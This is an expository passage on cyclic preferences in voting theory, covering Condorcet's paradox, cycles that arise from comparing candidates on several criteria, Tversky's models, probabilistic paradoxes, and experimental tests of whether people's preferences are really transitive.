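# Intransitive preferences in voting: how voters and groups come to have them, and how voting theory models them

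## What a cyclic preference is, and where in an election it can occur

Voting theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many votes into one decision. Nearly all of it assumes that each voter can rank the candidates from best to worst, but some voters may not be able to. Suppose a voter prefers candidate a to candidate b, b to c, and c to a. She can choose between any two of these candidates, but she can't rank all three, because for each one there is another she prefers. Her preference is called cyclic. It violates transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c.

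No ranking fits her, because whichever candidate goes on top, she prefers another one to it (c to a, a to b, b to c). Decision theorists often represent preferences by utilities, numbers that are higher for preferred options, but no utilities fit her either. They would have to satisfy $u(a) > u(b)$, $u(b) > u(c)$ and $u(c) > u(a)$, which together imply $u(a) > u(a)$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) states the general rule that such utilities exist only for preferences that are both transitive and complete, meaning that the preferences cover every pair of options. Nurmi points out in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* that such a voter has no maximum to aim at, because she prefers something else to whatever she picks.

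### The basic terms, on one example

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, a ranking places one of any two candidates above the other, places no candidate above itself, and is transitive. A tournament meets the first two conditions but need not be transitive, so it simply records one winner for every pair. The word comes from round-robin sport, where every player meets every other once, though here there are no draws. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) defines a tournament by two formal conditions, that at least one of any two different candidates beats the other, and that two candidates never beat each other. Every ranking is therefore a tournament, but a tournament may also contain a cyclic triple, which is three candidates A, B and C such that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A cyclic ballot is a single vote that contains at least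 one cyclic triple.

This example has five voters and three candidates, and abc means the ranking with a first and c last. Each cell shows which candidate the voter prefers.

| Voter | a or b | b or c | a or c | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a | abc |
| 2 | a | b | a | abc |
| 3 | b | b | a | bac |
| 4 | b | b | c | bca |
| 5 | a | b | c | cyclic |
| All five | a, 3–2 | b, 5–0 | a, 3–2 | abc |

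The bottom row shows the pooled comparisons, which are the results for each pair of candidates when all ballots are counted together. The margin is the number of ballots on one side minus the number on the other. It is 1 for a over b, 1 for a over c, and 5 for b over c. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals.

A candidate's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats within one tournament. In the bottom row, a has 2, b has 1 and c has 0. In voter 5's ballot, each candidate has 1.

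A candidate's Borda score is its total number of pairwise wins on all the ballots, regardless of who won each pair overall. Candidate a scores 3 + 3 = 6, b scores 2 + 5 = 7, and c scores 2 + 0 = 2, so b leads although a is the Condorcet winner. Textbooks usually define the Borda score by position, giving two points for first place among three candidates, one for second and none for last. The two methods agree on rankings, because a candidate's points equal the number of candidates below it. Voter 5's ballot has no first place, so only the count of wins applies to it.

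Voter 5's cyclic ballot gives each candidate one win, so removing it leaves the Borda order unchanged, with b on 6, a on 5 and c on 1. But a and b would then tie 2–2 head to head, and there would be no Condorcet winner. A cyclic ballot can therefore decide the result under one counting method without affecting it under another, which is one reason why it matters whether an election accepts such ballots.

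The last term is the distance between two ballots, which is the number of pairs of candidates on which they disagree. Voter 5's ballot disagrees with abc on one pair, a against c, so it is at distance 1 from abc. It is also at distance 1 from bca and cab, and at distance 2 from the other three rankings. Replacing her ballot with the nearest ranking to remove the cycle would therefore mean choosing among three equally near rankings, each with a different candidate on top.

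### Why three candidates are enough to look at

A tournament is intransitive exactly when it contains a cyclic triple. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, then transitivity fails, because it would require x to beat z. Conversely, suppose transitivity fails, so that for some candidates x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. The candidates x and z must be different, since otherwise x and y would each beat the other. Every pair in a tournament has a winner, so z beats x, and the three candidates form a cyclic triple.

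Without ties, any cycle of more than three options contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w. If y beats w, then w, x and y form a cycle, and if w beats y, then w, y and z do. Repeating this step reduces a cycle of any length to three. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove a version that allows ties, where a cycle needs at least one strict preference and the rest may be ties.

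Three candidates allow eight possible tournaments, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. Four candidates allow 64 tournaments, of which 24 are rankings, and five allow 1,024, of which 120 are rankings. Barnett reports in *The French Connection* that Condorcet worked out these totals in his *Essai* of 1785. With five candidates, a rule that requires rankings therefore excludes the 88 per cent of possible ballots that are cyclic, though this count doesn't show what voters actually submit.

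A voter's preferences can be cyclic among only some of the candidates. If we add a candidate d whom voter 5 prefers to a, b and c, she has a clear favourite, and the cycle affects only the places below d. Livson and Prokopenko make the same point about group results, where only a cycle through all the candidates leaves no order at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a voter with cyclic preferences supports no alternative, which is right for three candidates in a cycle but too strong for larger ballots.

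### Four things that resemble a cycle

A voter with incomplete preferences has no judgment about some pair of candidates, whereas a cyclic voter has one about every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps that reflection would resolve in only one way, gaps that could be resolved in several ways, and gaps that cannot be resolved. An example of the last is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse. Nurmi argues that completeness can fail even with only two options, where a cycle is impossible. Preferences can also be both incomplete and cyclic. Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* studies voting rules that accept both, and proposes splitting "indifference" into two notions: holding two candidates equal and being undecided between them.

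Indifference can also be intransitive. A drinker who likes her coffee unsweetened might be given 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. She can't taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last because many unnoticeable differences add up to a noticeable one. Some definitions, including Livson and Prokopenko's, count this as a cycle. But her strict preferences contain no cycle, and numbers can still represent her preferences if each cup has a utility and she prefers one cup to another only when its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. If x exceeds y by more than the threshold and y exceeds z by more than the threshold, then x also exceeds z by more than the threshold, so she prefers x to z.

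A ballot that forbids ties can be cyclic even when the voter's preferences are not. Suppose the drinker notices a difference of 500 grains but not of 400, and must name a winner for each pair among cups with 0, 400 and 800 grains. She prefers 0 to 800 but has to guess on the other two pairs. If she guesses 800 over 400 and 400 over 0, her ballot is cyclic. This happens a quarter of the time when the guesses are coin tosses.

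Preferences that change over time can have the same effect. On Monday, someone with the ranking abc says she prefers a to b and b to c. By Tuesday her ranking has changed to cab, and she says she prefers c to a. Her three answers form a cycle, although she had a ranking at every moment.

The most ordinary explanation for a cyclic ballot is a slip. Suppose a voter with the firm ranking abc marks the wrong candidate with probability $e$ on each pair, independently. Her ballot is cyclic if she slips only on a against c, with probability $e(1-e)^2$, or only on the other two pairs, with probability $e^2(1-e)$. The sum is $e(1-e)$. At a slip rate of 10 per cent, 9 per cent of ballots would be cyclic even if nobody had a cyclic preference. A single cyclic ballot is therefore weak evidence of a cyclic preference. The obvious check is to repeat the questions, since a cycle caused by slips should usually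 disappear and one that reflects a settled preference should recur. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamines data from more than 20 studies, requires evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", and finds that unambiguous evidence of such preferences was still lacking.

### Condorcet's paradox

In Condorcet's paradox, the best-known cycle in voting theory, majority preferences are intransitive although every voter's preferences are transitive. Suppose three voters submit the rankings abc, bca and cab. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so each comparison is decided 2–1. The majority preferences form a cyclic triple, there is no Condorcet winner, and every candidate has a Copeland score of 1 and a Borda score of 3. These are also the three rankings nearest to voter 5's cyclic ballot in the earlier example.

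Condorcet's own first case was less symmetrical. It has 60 voters, whose rankings can be reconstructed from Barnett's translation: 23 for abc, 17 for bca, 2 for bac, 10 for cab and 8 for cba. Candidate a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. Condorcet proposed to accept the pairwise results in order, starting with the largest majority, until they determine a winner. That keeps b over c and c over a, sets aside the narrow win of a over b, and elects b, who also has the highest Borda score (69, against 58 for a and 53 for c). Scholars still disagree about what he meant for elections with more candidates, but the instruction is clear enough for three. It cannot resolve the three-voter version, because all the majorities there are equal.

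Changing the voting rule does not by itself solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for three or more candidates can always produce a transitive result while it accepts every combination of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and decides each pair only by how voters compare those two. Livson and Prokopenko show that any rule meeting these four conditions will, for some set of ballots, produce a cycle through all the candidates. Borda's count always produces an order, possibly with ties, but it violates the condition on deciding pairs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes.

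### Three places for a cycle

A cycle can occur in one voter's ballot or in the pooled comparison of many ballots, and a cycle in one does not imply a cycle in the other. In Condorcet's paradox, three transitive ballots produce a cyclic pooled comparison. In the five-voter example, voter 5's ballot is cyclic, but the pooled comparison is still a transitive ranking.

We can sometimes tell the two apart by the size of the margins. A ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in a cyclic triple. If all $n$ ballots are rankings, the three links together receive at most $2n$ votes, so the weakest link gets at most two thirds of the voters and its margin is at most $n/3$. The three-voter paradox reaches that limit. So if every margin in a pooled cycle is more than a third of the electorate, some of the ballots must themselves be cyclic. Condorcet seems to have known the bound. He wrote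 that contradictory results cannot arise if one requires "a plurality of one third" before accepting a proposition, which is true if the plurality must be more than a third.

A third place to look for a cycle is in the facts that the ballots report on. Some votes express judgments of fact rather than preferences. Jurors vote on whether a defendant is guilty, and their votes are right or wrong whatever anyone prefers. Barnett's *The French Connection* explains that Condorcet thought of elections this way too. To him, "C is better than A" was either true or false, and the purpose of voting was to find the most probably true set of such propositions. He assumed that merit puts the candidates in order, so a cycle must contain at least one falsehood, and he read cyclic majorities as a sign of uncertainty among the voters.

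Some facts can themselves form a cycle. Yang (2017), in *Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences*, notes that in sport one player commonly beats a second, who beats a third, who beats the first. An expert who correctly predicted all three matches would have to submit a cyclic ballot, and any ranking she gave would contain an error. The mathematics is the same for every kind of cycle. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026), a statistical paper on paired comparisons, describes a circular triad in such data as exactly the local form of a Condorcet cycle. A diagram of three arrows in a circle therefore looks the same whether it records a preference, a majority or a run of match results, but the right response depends on which it is.

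Standard voting theory allows a cycle only when voters' preferences are pooled. Nurmi describes the assumption that individual preferences are complete and transitive as the starting point of modern social choice theory. Condorcet had already argued forcefully that a voting method should ignore voters whose preferences are cyclic. Yang, by contrast, lets each voter submit any tournament, including a cyclic one. A tournament solution (a rule that picks a non-empty set of best candidates from any tournament) then determines which candidates the voter approves.

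Yang describes four situations that can produce cyclic ballots. When a voter compares candidates on several criteria, a different criterion or a different majority of criteria may decide each pair. When there are a great many candidates, voters may be asked to compare two at a time instead of ranking them all, so a voter's answers need not form an order. A betting company may ask experts to predict the winner of every match between two players, and their predictions can be as cyclic as the results of real matches. Finally, a party, a university department or a set of robots may have to submit one group vote for its members. Three members with the rankings abc, bca and cab then submit a cyclic ballot, although no individual has a cyclic preference.

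## Comparing candidates on several criteria

Voters often judge candidates on more than one criterion, and some sensible ways of combining the criteria produce a cyclic preference. Nurmi gives the example of comparing three universities, A, B and C, on research (scholarly publications), teaching (degrees) and outside impact (such as expert assignments and media visibility).

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
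|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A | B | C |
| Teaching | B | C | A |
| Outside impact | C | A | B |

If the criteria matter about equally, it is natural to prefer whichever university is better on most of them. A is better than B on research and impact, B is better than C on research and teaching, and C is better than A on teaching and impact. These preferences form a cyclic triple, and anyone who holds them can defend each one in the same way, because the preferred university is better on two of the three criteria.

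This is Condorcet's paradox within one voter's preferences, so the cycle is already on that voter's ballot before any votes are combined. The rows of the table are the rankings abc, bca and cab from the three-voter version, with criteria in place of voters. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny observe in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding* that one can move between the two subjects just by exchanging the words "criterion" and "voter".

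Nurmi credits the point to the mathematician Kenneth May. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), May used experiments and theoretical arguments to suggest that in many economic situations no utility theory fits people's preferences even approximately, because utilities require transitivity.

An earlier theorem of May's, from 1952, helps to justify the "better on most criteria" rule. As Bouyssou and colleagues explain, the theorem shows that simple majority is the only method for choosing between two candidates that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and lets any one voter's change of mind break a tie. If we replace voters with criteria, someone who thinks the criteria equally important, and knows only which option is better on each, has good reason to decide every pair by majority. But the theorem covers one pair at a time, so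 it doesn't guarantee that the resulting preferences will be transitive.

Criteria usually differ in importance, as Bouyssou and colleagues point out, but unequal weights often leave the cycle in place. Suppose research has a weight of 40, teaching 35 and impact 25. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The cycle remains as long as every criterion carries less than half of the total. If research carries more than half, it alone decides every comparison, and the overall preference is the research ranking.

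With enough criteria, simple majority can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, as McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*. To make a beat b among four candidates without affecting any other pair, we can use two criteria with the rankings abcd and dcab. Both put a above b, and they order every other pair in opposite ways, so those preferences cancel out. Four candidates make six pairs, so twelve criteria, two for each pair, are enough to produce any of the 64 possible tournaments.

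### Small and large differences

A voter who only counts criteria ignores how large each advantage is. Taking the sizes into account doesn't necessarily prevent cycles, and it can even cause them. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer therefore treats one applicant as brighter only if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise chooses the more experienced one. Here are three applicants for whom this policy produces a cycle:

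| Applicant | IQ score | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 120 | 6 years |
| y | 123 | 4 years |
| z | 126 | 2 years |

Applicants x and y are only 3 points apart, so the employer prefers x, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer prefers y to z. But z scores 6 points more than x, so the employer prefers z to x.

Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but the employer uses a second criterion to decide between applicants who are too similar on the first. If the second criterion ranks the applicants in the opposite order, the small differences on the first add up until the first criterion decides the choice, and the employer's preferences form a cycle.

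The rule is a limiting case of what Tversky calls the additive difference model. In this model, a voter compares candidates x and y one criterion at a time. Let $u_i(x_i)$ be the value she places on x's performance on criterion $i$. A difference function $\varphi_i$ then converts the gap between the candidates on that criterion into a number of points for or against x, and she prefers x to y when the points add up to more than zero:

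$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_i\big(u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i)\big) > 0$$

Each function is increasing, so a larger advantage adds more points. Each also satisfies $\varphi_i(-\delta) = -\varphi_i(\delta)$, so an advantage counts the same whether x or y has it. For the employer, the function for intelligence is zero up to the threshold and then jumps high enough to outweigh experience.

A cycle doesn't require a sharp threshold. Suppose that in Nurmi's example the best university on each criterion scores 3, the second 2 and the worst 1. Compared with B, A is then 1 point ahead on research, 2 points behind on teaching and 1 point ahead on impact. The outcome depends on how the voter treats the large gap relative to the small ones:

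| How a gap counts | A compared with B | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | none |
| By its square root (large gaps discounted) | 1 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.59 | A |
| By its square (small gaps discounted) | 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 | B |

The comparisons of B with C and of C with A involve the same three gaps, so they come out the same way. A voter who discounts large gaps prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as does a voter who counts criteria. A voter who discounts small gaps has the opposite cycle, preferring B to A, A to C and C to B. Both voters consider all three criteria and treat them alike.

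Tversky proved which difference functions guarantee transitivity:

- With one criterion, all of them do.
- With two criteria, the functions must be the same apart from a change of unit, so that $\varphi_1(\delta) = \varphi_2(t\delta)$ for some positive number $t$.
- With three or more criteria, every function must be linear, so that $\varphi_i(\delta) = t_i\delta$ for some positive number $t_i$.

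The condition for two criteria is weaker because the curvature makes no difference when there are only two. If the gaps are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the voter prefers x when $\varphi_2(t\delta_1) + \varphi_2(\delta_2) > 0$. Since the function is increasing and treats gaps in either direction alike, this holds exactly when $t\delta_1 + \delta_2 > 0$, which is a comparison of weighted sums. The curvature matters with a third criterion because the voter may have to weigh two small advantages against one large one. The employer's preferences cycle with only two criteria because the function for intelligence has a threshold and the one for experience does not.

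The theorem covers all the options that the criteria could describe. A voter with a curved function who uses three or more criteria must therefore have a cycle somewhere among those options, but she may still be able to rank the few candidates who are standing. Pirlot and Bouyssou have since fully axiomatized a more general family of models, which also allow cycles but don't require the voter to add or subtract anything.

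Tversky gives several reasons why people might compare options one criterion at a time. It's easier to judge the difference in intelligence between two applicants than to judge the combined effect of one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability. A person choosing between two houses can also let roughly equal differences in style and location cancel out, then consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money. How voters get their information may matter too. If each candidate appears separately to present views on every issue, Tversky expects voters to form an overall judgment of each one, which leads to a ranking. If all the candidates instead address one issue at a time, he expects voters to compare them issue by issue, which can lead to a cycle.

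### Choosing the candidate who will probably do better

Cycles can also arise when a voter cares about only one thing but is uncertain how much of it each candidate would deliver. This is the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, named after the mathematicians who described it in 1959. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) illustrates it with a broker who chooses among three portfolios with independent returns and earns a reward for picking the one that performs best over the next year.

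| Portfolio | Return |
|---|---|
| A | $4 million with probability 2/3, $1 million with probability 1/3 |
| B | $3 million for certain |
| C | $5 million with probability 1/3, $2 million with probability 2/3 |

A does better than B whenever it returns $4 million, which has a probability of 2/3. B does better than C whenever C returns $2 million, which also has a probability of 2/3. C does better than A if it returns $5 million, or if it returns $2 million and A returns $1 million. The probability of that is 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. So if the broker can choose between only two portfolios at a time, her best choices form a cycle. All three portfolios return $3 million on average, so an investor who cared only about averages would be indifferent between them.

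A voter who cares only about economic growth can also have intransitive preferences if they prefer whichever of two candidates would probably deliver more of it. Each possible combination of outcomes then acts as a criterion, and its probability acts as the weight. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) describes this as an individual's version of Condorcet's paradox. In Tversky's model, the voter has an extreme difference function, which records which candidate is ahead and gives no extra weight to a larger lead.

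Three dice show the effect with less arithmetic. Each number appears on two faces: 2, 4 and 9 on the first die, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Steinhaus and Trybula had a more practical case in mind, in which engineers compare the strength of randomly selected steel bars.

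We can also ask how large all three probabilities can be at once. In the portfolio example, let $p$ be the probability that A returns its higher amount, and let C return its lower amount with the same probability. Then A beats B with probability $p$, and B beats C with probability $p$. C loses to A only if C returns $2 million and A returns $4 million, so C beats A with probability $1 - p^2$. The three probabilities are equal when $p = 1 - p^2$, which gives

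$$p = \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.618$$

Usiskin (1964) showed in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* that in any cycle of three independent options, at least one option beats the next with a probability of 61.8 per cent or less. Butler and Pogrebna state this bound for options with three equally likely outcomes, but such options can't reach it, because their chances of winning are always a whole number of ninths. In a cycle of such options, the lowest of the three winning probabilities can be at most 5/9, as with the dice.

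Usiskin's limit for three options rises to 2/3 if the outcomes can depend on one another. When all ballots are rankings, the smallest majority in a three-candidate Condorcet cycle has the same limit, for the same reason. Longer cycles have higher limits. With independent options, the limit is 2/3 for four options and about 73 per cent for ten, and it approaches 75 per cent as the number grows.

So far the voter has known the probabilities. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, consider a decision maker who instead draws one sample from each option whenever she compares two, and prefers the one with the better result. A voter would do something similar if she imagined a new term in office for both candidates each time she compared a pair. The probability that her answers formed a cycle would then be at most 8/27, or about 30 per cent. Options with the same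 probabilities as the three portfolios reach that limit. But this cycle depends on which samples she happens to draw, so it may disappear if she answers the questions again, whereas the broker's cycle is the same every time.

### A voter with several ideal points

Spatial models of voting represent each candidate as a point in a space whose axes are issues, such as taxation and immigration. In the simplest version, each voter has one ideal point and prefers whichever candidate is closer to it. Such a voter's preferences can't form a cycle, because if A is closer than B and B is closer than C, then A is closer than C.

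*Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Feld and Grofman 1990) models a voter as having several ideal points, one for each perspective from which she looks at the issues, such as parent, taxpayer or employee. She prefers the candidate who is closer to a majority of her ideal points, as if she were holding a vote in her head. Her preferences can therefore form cycles, just as those of a group can, but the geometry limits where the cycles occur.

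To find the limit, choose any direction in the space and draw a line at right angles to it through the median ideal point, so that no more than half of the ideal points lie on either side. Feld and Grofman call this a preference line. If two candidates differ only along the chosen direction, the voter prefers the one closer to the line. There is a preference line for every direction, and the smallest circle that touches all of them is the voter's shell. Its centre serves as a rough ideal point, and its radius $r$ measures how far her perspectives are from sharing a single ideal point. If all her ideal points coincide, the radius is zero.

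Suppose that candidate x is at distance $d_x$ from the centre and candidate y is at distance $d_y$. The voter must prefer x if

$$d_y > d_x + 2r$$

The proof uses the line midway between x and y, at right angles to the segment joining them. The voter prefers x if the preference line parallel to this midline is on x's side of it. Since every preference line passes within $r$ of the centre, it is enough for the centre to be on x's side of the midline and more than $r$ from it. The distance from the centre to the midline is $(d_y^2 - d_x^2)/2D$, where $D$ is the distance between x and y. Since $D$ is at most $d_x + d_y$, this distance is at least $(d_y - d_x)/2$, which is more than $r$ whenever the condition holds.

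For example, suppose a voter's three ideal points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from its centre. Her shell is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, so its radius is 1. She therefore prefers a candidate 1 unit from the centre to any candidate more than 3 units from it. Only candidates at similar distances from the centre can form a cycle. Feld and Grofman compare this with tennis, where we wouldn't expect number 100 to beat the top player if the top player beats number 50 and number 50 beats number 100.

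Candidates at similar distances from the centre need not resemble each other. If three candidates are evenly spaced around the centre of the same triangle, 10 units from it, and are then rotated slightly so that none is exactly in line with an ideal point, the voter's preferences among them are cyclic, although the candidates are more than 17 units apart. The bound therefore limits how much better one member of a cycle can be than another in the voter's judgement, but not how much their policies differ.

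Feld and Grofman also show where a cyclic triple must lie. The three candidates form a triangle, and one circle passes through its corners. If the triangle is equilateral, the voter can have a cycle only if the centre of that circle is less than $2r$ from the centre of her shell. In general, the distance must be less than $r/\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the triangle's smallest angle, so the condition is less restrictive for long, thin triangles.

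The smaller the shell, the more this restricts cycles. Feld and Grofman expect shells to be small, which is why they use the phrase "nearly transitive" in their title, but they give no measurements. A voter whose perspectives conflict sharply could have a large shell and cycle among candidates at quite different distances from its centre.

### When criteria cannot produce a cycle

A voter who gives each candidate one overall score before comparing them can't have a cyclic preference, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The most familiar method is a weighted sum, in which she rates each candidate on each criterion, multiplies each rating by the criterion's importance and adds up the results. As Tversky notes, any other formula also prevents cycles, provided that a candidate's score doesn't depend on the opponent.

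A weighted sum requires the voter to say how much an advantage on one criterion is worth in terms of another. But she might know that one candidate is more honest than another without being able to say by how much. Bouyssou and colleagues liken methods that use only the order of the options on each criterion to Condorcet's method, and they liken methods that use the size of the differences to Borda's. Given Arrow's theorem, they find it unsurprising that the methods that use only the order often yield overall preferences that are hard to turn into a recommendation.

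A compromise is to add up each candidate's ranks on the criteria, which requires no judgment about the size of the differences between candidates. But the result may depend on who else is standing. One of Bouyssou and colleagues' voting examples shows this if we treat its three voters as criteria. Two criteria rank four candidates in the order b, a, c, d, and the third ranks them a, c, d, b. Candidate a has ranks of 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, while b has 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. Lower is better, so the voter prefers a. If c and d withdraw, a's total is still 5 but b's falls to 4, so she prefers b. To avoid cycles with this method, she must work out the ranks once, for the whole field, and use them for every pair. If she works them out again for each pair, she is just counting the criteria on which each candidate is better, and her preferences may cycle.

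Counting criteria also avoids cycles if the criteria order the options in sufficiently similar ways. The best-known condition of this kind is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in elections. It holds if we can arrange the options in a line so that, on every criterion, they get worse as we move away from the best one in either direction. Suppose, for instance, that it holds when we line up three universities by size, with teaching best at the smallest, research best at the largest and outside impact best at the middle one. The middle university is then not the worst on any criterion. We can't arrange Nurmi's universities in such a line, because each is the worst on some criterion.

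With an odd number of equally important criteria, single-peakedness rules out cycles. If we order the criteria from left to right by the position of their top-ranked options, the middle criterion's top option beats every option to its left, because the middle criterion and all those after it rank it higher, and together they are a majority. By the same reasoning, it beats every option to its right. We can then remove this winner and repeat the argument until every option is ranked. One unusual criterion can be enough to break single-peakedness.

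Two other conditions prevent cycles. The first is that every set of two or more options can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks every option in one group above every option in the other. The criteria may disagree about which group is better, but there must again be an odd number of them. The second is that any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of options. In Nurmi's example, any two criteria disagree about two pairs.

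*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies all three conditions to tests of AI language models, where the criteria are measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity. On a logic test, those three measures ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Across many sets of models and 57 subjects, three measures of accuracy gave a transitive result in 100 per cent of cases, but one measure of accuracy combined with speed and brevity did so in only 81 per cent.

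## Whether people's preferences really are cyclic

A person who compares options one criterion at a time can end up with a cyclic preference, but this doesn't show that anyone actually does. Psychologists and economists have looked for such people since the 1950s, mostly by asking students to choose between lotteries, and they still disagree about what they have found. The results are hard to interpret because experimenters can observe only choices. Someone may choose a over b, b over c and c over a because she has a cyclic preference, because she made a mistake, or because her ranking changed between questions.

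### Marriage partners and gambles

In the best-known experiment in May's 1954 paper, 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain-looking and well off, y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The partners therefore ranked xyz on intelligence, yzx on looks and zxy on wealth, the same pattern as in Nurmi's comparison of universities. Seventeen students (27 per cent) preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and none had the opposite cycle. The students' cycle is the one that results from choosing the partner who is better on more criteria.

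Slips can't easily explain this. Of the 38 students who preferred x to y and y to z, 21 preferred x to z and 17 preferred z to x. If all 38 had ranked the partners xyz, choosing between x and z should have been easiest, since those were their first and last choices. But May asked each question only once, so we can't tell whether the 17 would have given the same answers again.

Tversky (1969) did repeat his questions. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

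| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Average winnings | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as part of a wheel, and these parts looked almost the same for neighbouring gambles. Tversky expected some people to choose like the employer in his example about job applicants. They would choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, but between a and e by the chance of winning, because there the difference in chances was obvious.

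Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way. Each of them chose from all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier choices harder to remember. He took a person to prefer whichever gamble in a pair she chose more than half the time, and by that standard he found cyclic preferences.

Ranyard, Montgomery, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of the experiment and fitted a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model to each person's choices. The model fitted most people well, and many of them violated transitivity in the way it predicted, judging by the gamble they chose more often in each pair. Many of the transitive patterns matched an even simpler rule of comparing the gambles on only one feature.

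### A ranking that changes between questions

Tversky's way of counting applies majority rule to one person's answers on different occasions, treating each answer as a vote, so it can produce Condorcet's paradox. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober make this objection in *Transitivity of preferences*. They describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always lets her choose between two of three places: an alumni centre (a), a library (b) and a coffee shop (c). She chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two times in three.

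She explains that she picks whichever place is closer to where she has been teaching. She teaches in a different building each day, so from nearest to farthest the places rank abc on Mondays, bca on Wednesdays and cab on Fridays. She has a ranking every time she chooses, so her preferences are not cyclic at any given moment.

Tversky's standard is known as weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then she must also choose a over c at least half the time. The adviser fails, because she chooses a over c only a third of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a different test, the triangle inequality. If $P_{ab}$ is the proportion of times that she chooses a over b, it requires

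$$P_{ab} + P_{bc} - P_{ac} \le 1$$

Anyone who has some ranking at every moment must satisfy this inequality. Since $P_{ac} = 1 - P_{ca}$, it is equivalent to $P_{ab} + P_{bc} + P_{ca} \le 2$, which holds because a ranking can include at most two of the three preferences $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$.

The table applies both tests to the adviser and to a second adviser from the same article:

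| | a over b | b over c | a over c | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | passes (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1) |
| Second adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | passes | fails (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1) |

No mixture of rankings could produce the second adviser's choices, even though she looks more consistent than the first. For a mixture to fit, she would have to choose a over c at least 80 per cent of the time. A mixture can produce the first adviser's choices, but they are at the limit of what mixtures of rankings allow.

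Most of the older evidence for cyclic preferences is weak when judged by the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of pooled data from earlier experiments, including May's. Twelve were inconsistent with a mixture of rankings, but only four significantly so at the 5 per cent level, and about five could be expected by chance. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the inequality, but only one did so significantly. The team then repeated his experiment on 18 students without screening anyone, and added two new sets of gambles. Only one student broke the inequality significantly, on two of the three sets.

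Counting cyclic triples can't replace a test like this, because a single reversed preference can create many of them. Suppose someone orders 102 options consistently, except that she prefers the last to the first. Her ballot is at distance 1 from a ranking, but it contains 100 cyclic triples.

### Asking everything twice

The triangle inequality has its own weakness, because people with cyclic preferences can pass it. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, gives an example in which a third of the participants prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank a above b and b above c. The two cycles cancel out, so the group chooses a over b, b over c and a over c, each two times in three. It passes both tests, although two thirds of its members have cyclic preferences.

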